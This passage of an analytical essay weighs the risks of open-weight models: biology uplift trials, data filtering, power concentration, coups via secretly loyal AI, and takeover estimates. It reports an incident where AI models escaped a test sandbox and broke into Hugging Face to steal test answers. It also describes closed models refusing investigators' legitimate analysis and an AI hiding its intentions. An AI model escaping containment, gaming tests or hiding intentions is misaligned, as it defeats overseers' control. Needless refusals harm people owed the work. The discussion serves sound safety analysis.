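The first controlled trials found no clear uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarises two of them. The RAND Corporation had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. A study of GPT-4 also found no significant effect. However, RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023, and both studies were small enough to miss a real difference.

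*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in an actual laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models of the time. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

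The models may still have helped a little. Participants who had them tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were useful, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

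The result was very different on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult written and programming problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without models on three of the four tests where the researchers could compare the two groups. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so a more skilful user could probably have got better results.

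These trials had different results for 1a3orn's two requirements. Zhang and colleagues showed that a search engine is no longer a good substitute for a model. Hong and colleagues found that beginners with a model still mostly failed at lab work, as you'd expect if practical skill is a large part of the obstacle. We can't infer much from either trial about trained scientists, who already have some of that skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

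The study by Zhang and colleagues also complicates Mowshowitz's argument. Its participants used mainly closed models, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards, and enforceable safeguards are of little use if they barely work. Closed models seem to have become stricter since. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused most of the requests in a 2026 test of computational biology, while K3 did better on it than any earlier open model. He found no sign that K3 had any biological safeguards, and complained that nobody was routinely running standard biological risk tests on open models.

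At least one developer, Reflection, an American company that builds open models, compared its Beam model with K3 in a trial before release. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices used one of the two models to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

K3 is already public, so it is a sensible baseline for measuring what one more release adds. But the comparison gets easier to pass with every stronger model released. If each developer only has to show that its model is no more than slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger can rise a long way without any single release looking like a mistake.

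### Can anything fix it?

The most direct challenge to "nothing can fix this" is to train models without the dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the training data, then trained models from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training, and the models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted extensive efforts to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods.

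This is an exception to Mowshowitz's rule, because removing refusals can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. 1a3orn had partly anticipated this. After the hackathon's researchers said that extra training on virology papers hadn't noticeably improved their altered model, 1a3orn replied that developers could presumably leave virology out and publish the rest safely.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when they were given it, for example through a search tool. They were also small, with 6.9 billion weights, and K3 has about 400 times as many. A much larger model might be able to use the general biology it had read to work out some of the missing information.

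Filtering also looks much less promising for hacking. Mowshowitz argues that hacking and programming are largely the same skill, so a developer can't easily remove one and keep the other. K3 may be slight evidence against this. One user found it oddly weak on security tests, and another guessed that it had learned partly from the outputs of closed models that refuse such tasks. That would amount to accidental filtering, but K3 still completed the government testers' simulated network attack once.

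Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI did roughly what Mowshowitz had asked of Meta a year earlier. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then measured the result. The model remained weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology it was perhaps slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI judged this acceptable and published the weights.

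The test gave OpenAI much better evidence that the release was safe than a count of refusals would have. It can't account for techniques that people invent later, and an outsider might find something the company's own researchers missed. The test also doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and Mowshowitz advises keeping a model private if it fails.

Companies may be able to provide some of the benefits of openness without publishing a model's weights. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion from the researcher Neil Chowdhury that companies let selected outsiders examine a model's internals under controlled conditions. He admits that the weights could still leak. This access would help safety researchers, but not a hospital that needs to run a model on its own machines.

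In 2026 Casper and another group of researchers published a survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which lists 16 unsolved problems. These include filtering data, making models harder to alter, and finding out what people do with a model after its release. The survey describes the field as just getting started, with few safety tools designed for open models. Developers can withhold some kinds of knowledge from a model and test it before release, but they have no reliable way to stop people misusing the abilities it keeps.

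## Whether power concentration or proliferation is the larger danger

If nobody can stop people misusing a released model, developers could instead keep their best models on their own servers. Defenders of open weights think this would be worse, because a few companies and governments would then control a technology that everyone else depends on.

### The case against concentration

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, made this case in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was answering a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for companies developing the most capable models. His reasoning has five steps:

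1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to keep the model itself private and give the public a restricted interface.
2. People with the full model can do far more than people with the interface. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build a better one.
3. Their lead therefore grows, until rivals can't compete and even governments know less than the companies they regulate.
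4. Anyone who wants power now has to get hold of a full model. They can train one, steal one, or work their way to the top of a company that has one or an agency that licenses them.
5. Publishing the weights gives everyone the full model. Most people mean no harm, and they can use it to protect themselves.

Howard warned that a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would rather regulate what people do with AI, for instance in medicine, and secure the laboratories and equipment an attacker would need.

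Some of Howard's predictions now look wrong. He thought any large company could train its own model for about $100 million, and that gamers might pool their graphics cards to train open ones, but the strongest open models still come from a few well-funded companies. In July 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak observed that AI systems keep getting bigger and moving into larger data centres. *All Watched Over* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory, concludes that concentration could be the "default path". This trend makes Howard's worry more serious, but it also means openness depends on a few rich companies choosing to publish their models.

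Ben Brooks concedes as much in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He noticed that American companies were starting to make a habit of publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed. If that continues, he expects "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". With an open model, an auditor can look for hidden faults before a hospital relies on it, and the hospital can adapt the model without sending patient data to the developer. Customers of a closed company have to trust its promises of privacy. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, adds that the companies decide which research is allowed at the frontier.

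Belrose's reasons are slightly different. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* she fears a sudden jump in progress partly because it would give immense power to one or a few AIs. In a comment under the essay she suggests that publishing weights makes such a jump less likely because it spreads capabilities more widely. She also favours openness on principle. She accepts that misuse is a real concern but thinks it is exaggerated, and describes herself as "in favor of" openness "but with reservations".

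Belrose's optimism about alignment makes the concentration of power more frightening. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, but an AI that reliably does what its owner wants would not refuse. Pope, Belrose's co-author, argued in 2023 that rich people and governments would be able to buy loyal intelligence directly, and that an AI could read most of a population's messages.

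In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. They described three routes. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal to him. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that many institutions then adopt. Or a few people could keep the best systems for planning and hacking to themselves. Open weights would help most against exclusive access, and might help outsiders find a secret loyalty. They would do little to stop a leader from replacing officials and soldiers, since a government could download an open model and train it to obey. The Forethought researchers also suggested sharing the best systems among several independent bodies, which wouldn't require publishing them.

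### What weights are worth without computers

Kimi K3 shows how much power a download gives. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least twenty of them just to hold K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would also do, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars. A university or a hospital group could afford that, but few households could. (Smaller models are another matter. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* points out that many open models run on a laptop.)

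People who can't afford the hardware still benefit from open weights because they can buy access from competing providers. If one provider raises its prices or bans a customer, another can sell the same model, which gives customers real bargaining power. Open weights give people less protection against being outmatched. A government with a thousand such servers can run a thousand times as much AI as a university with one, and most people who download a model can't build a better one.

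Open models' lag in capability may further weaken them as a check on concentrated power. Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, complained that a widely read forecast of superintelligence left out open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecast's lead author, replied that once AI was rapidly improving itself, a year's lag would be "so long that it means irrelevance". If he is right, open models won't be much of a counterweight when concentration is most dangerous.

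Dickson asked why a model that might wipe out humanity in 2028 would be harmless in 2029, when anyone could download an equally capable one. Kokotajlo answered, without much confidence, that superintelligent AIs would by then have unprecedented powers of surveillance and would probably catch any terrorists. He also thought that in his darker scenario the AIs would preemptively attack rivals who posed a real threat. So in this forecast, proliferation is harmless only because power is already extremely concentrated.

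Openness would also do nothing about the danger Amodei fears most, which is that an authoritarian state trains a model in secret and gives it only to its army and security services.

### Openness that ends in surveillance

Mowshowitz thinks releasing a sufficiently advanced model would itself lead to centralised control. Unless humans lost control altogether, he argues, those still in control would start monitoring what everyone else does. He expects the result to be at best a partial panopticon and at worst an authoritarian dystopia, and writes that keeping the model private would have "kept everyone a lot more free".

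Howard predicted surveillance too, but from the opposite policy. He argued that governments couldn't enforce limits on training without monitoring chips and personal computers.

Mowshowitz currently has the stronger argument. Training a frontier model takes a large building full of expensive chips, and a government can inspect those buildings without reading anyone's messages. Policing a released model means watching everyone who might have a copy. But Howard's point gets stronger as cheap training gets more useful. A commenter under Dickson's post described a small model that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after $4,500 of extra training, which no data-centre inspector would notice. Mowshowitz's argument also applies only to models so dangerous that governments won't tolerate them in private hands, and no open model has yet provoked that reaction.

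### Whether safety research needs the weights

Defenders also argue that closing models would slow work on AI safety. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, imagined that nobody had published a large model since 2019, leaving outside researchers with little to study beyond BERT, an early Google language model. They could have done almost none of the research that used GPT-2 and Llama to study the internals of language models.

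Millidge guessed that even the biggest labs each had at most about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability, and that their projects tended to be similar. He thought thousands of students and hobbyists would try a wider range of ideas. He also argued that closing models hurts safety more than capabilities, because a company can build a product through an interface, while alignment researchers usually need to examine or change the weights.

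He said he would change his mind if open models started to advance the frontier themselves, or if someone released agents that could escape their users and survive on their own on the internet.

In reply, Mowshowitz proposes giving researchers supervised access to the weights without publishing them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees in *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* (2025) that better access would make open weights much less valuable for research. Millidge's point about variety still counts against this proposal, because companies would choose who got access and might turn away an unknown student with an odd idea.

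It's also unclear whether safety researchers need the largest models. A commenter under Greenblatt's essay found little sign of anyone using the full DeepSeek R1 for safety research; people were using versions with 8 or 32 billion weights. Someone replied that researchers also used a 70-billion-weight Llama and would move to bigger models over time. But if small models are enough for most of this work, developers could publish those and keep their frontier models closed with little loss to safety research.

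### Ngo, Greenblatt and Alexander

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said in 2024 that open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could prepare for the big risks before everyone had the model. He starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, but expects attack to outpace defence in the long run because we can strengthen our infrastructure against new weapons but can do little to strengthen our bodies.

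Ngo thinks people worry too much about terrorists. He is more afraid of a state such as North Korea becoming able to kill billions. He also doubts that a rogue open model would gain much power by spreading across the internet, and worries more about power grabs by AIs already working inside influential institutions.

Ngo wanted open models to lag by roughly as much as they did when he wrote. The lag is now a matter of months, which makes his backup plan more relevant. If open models caught up, he would require developers to wait for a fixed period before releasing a model's weights, so that others could use the model to improve their defences. He didn't say how long the wait should be. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after announcing the model, which is little time to repair the world's software.

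Greenblatt estimated that releasing open models good enough to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Nearly all of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a terrible pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thought such models would raise the yearly chance of something similar by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies an increase about three times as large, or some chance of a pandemic worse than COVID.

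He nevertheless thought release would probably do more good than harm, because it helps outside safety research and makes the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average across all outcomes, or about 1.6 billion people. He did not estimate how much release would lower that number, but a reduction of only one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths.

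That makes the conclusion look easy to reach, but also fragile, because nobody can measure effects that small. If release instead raised the risk of takeover by the same tiny proportion, perhaps by helping people build dangerous AI sooner, it would double the harm rather than cancel it. Greenblatt seems to appreciate this difficulty. He called release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and declined to campaign for it, though he also thought people worried about takeover shouldn't campaign against it. When OpenAI published its larger gpt-oss model that August, he guessed it would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation and still thought the release worthwhile.

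He expects to turn against open weights once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

Alexander is neutral for a more political reason. He thinks governments are reluctant to prepare for disasters but eager to react to them, so campaigners should save their influence for dangers where the first disaster would be too late. He counts AI takeover among these because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it could win. He doesn't count criminal hacking, because he expects it to cause billions of dollars in damage, followed by a panic and a ban.

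He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments first. The strongest counterargument he considers is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attack between those two stages. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention.

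If governments wait for a disaster before banning open-weight models, the ban can stop later releases but can't delete the model that caused the disaster. Stopping later releases is enough if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The ban would also need China's cooperation, since most of the best open models are Chinese.

Alexander thinks the defenders have a point about freedom. An open model is the only kind a user can really own, and he can imagine that making the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He would be shocked if the defenders avoided a disaster, but he thinks they should have the chance to try.

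### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced K3, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it didn't know whose. Five days later OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had done it. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, guessed that Hugging Face might have the test answers, and broke in to steal them.

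Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's investigators gave records of the attack to leading closed models, which refused to analyse them because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

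Defenders of open weights felt vindicated. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". Willison called the episode "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, took it as a sign that the first serious AI disaster will probably start inside a frontier lab. He argued that open models come out after testing and after similar closed ones have been in use for a while. He worried more about leaks and about a few chief executives making choices for all of humanity.

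Mowshowitz thought the incident confirmed an old prediction that an AI with a narrow goal would grab whatever would help it succeed. The muted public reaction also made him doubt that governments will act before people get hurt. Alexander cites the same incident as evidence that governments do react once something has happened, so the two disagree mainly about how bad the first disaster has to be to make governments act.

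The incident is poor evidence for publishing frontier weights, although the defenders are right that a closed lab can lose control of its models and that investigators need a model that won't refuse to help them. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face special access to its models, which would have solved the problem if it had come earlier. The models attacked while some of their safeguards were off, and anybody can run a published model that way. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

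### A worked comparison

An invented example shows which disagreements matter most. Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a frontier model, and that human extinction counts as 100 points of harm, a lasting tyranny as 50 and a disaster caused by misuse as 10. The change in expected harm from each outcome is its score times the change in its probability if the model is released. The net harm of release is then M + L − C, where M and L are the harm added through misuse and through loss of control, and C is the harm removed by spreading power more widely.

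Suppose release raises the chance of a misuse disaster by one percentage point, so M = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and lowers the chance of lasting tyranny from 10% to 8%, so C = 0.02 × 50 = 1. Someone who thinks like Yudkowsky might believe that release also raises the chance of extinction by five points, so L = 0.05 × 100 = 5, while someone who thinks like Belrose might put the increase at a tenth of a point, so L = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

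| Invented case | M | L | C | Net harm of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's view of control | 0.1 | 5 | 1 | +4.1 |
| Belrose's view of control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Belrose's view, but weights do little without computers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Belrose's view, but release brings mass surveillance | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | +1.2 |

In this example, L has to fall below 0.9 to change Yudkowsky's verdict to Belrose's. Concern about tyranny isn't enough to change it, because even if release removed the entire 10% risk of tyranny, C would be only 5, which is less than the combined 5.1 for M and L. This is why arguments about corporate power do little to persuade people who expect AI to escape everyone's control.

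Belrose's conclusion is easier to overturn. It holds only if C is greater than 0.2, so she has to defend the claim that open weights spread power against both the objection about computers and Mowshowitz's prediction of surveillance. A misuse estimate ten times higher would also reverse her conclusion.

Millidge and Greenblatt question whether L is positive. If outside research on public weights lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, L would be −1, and release would be the better choice even if it did nothing to spread power.
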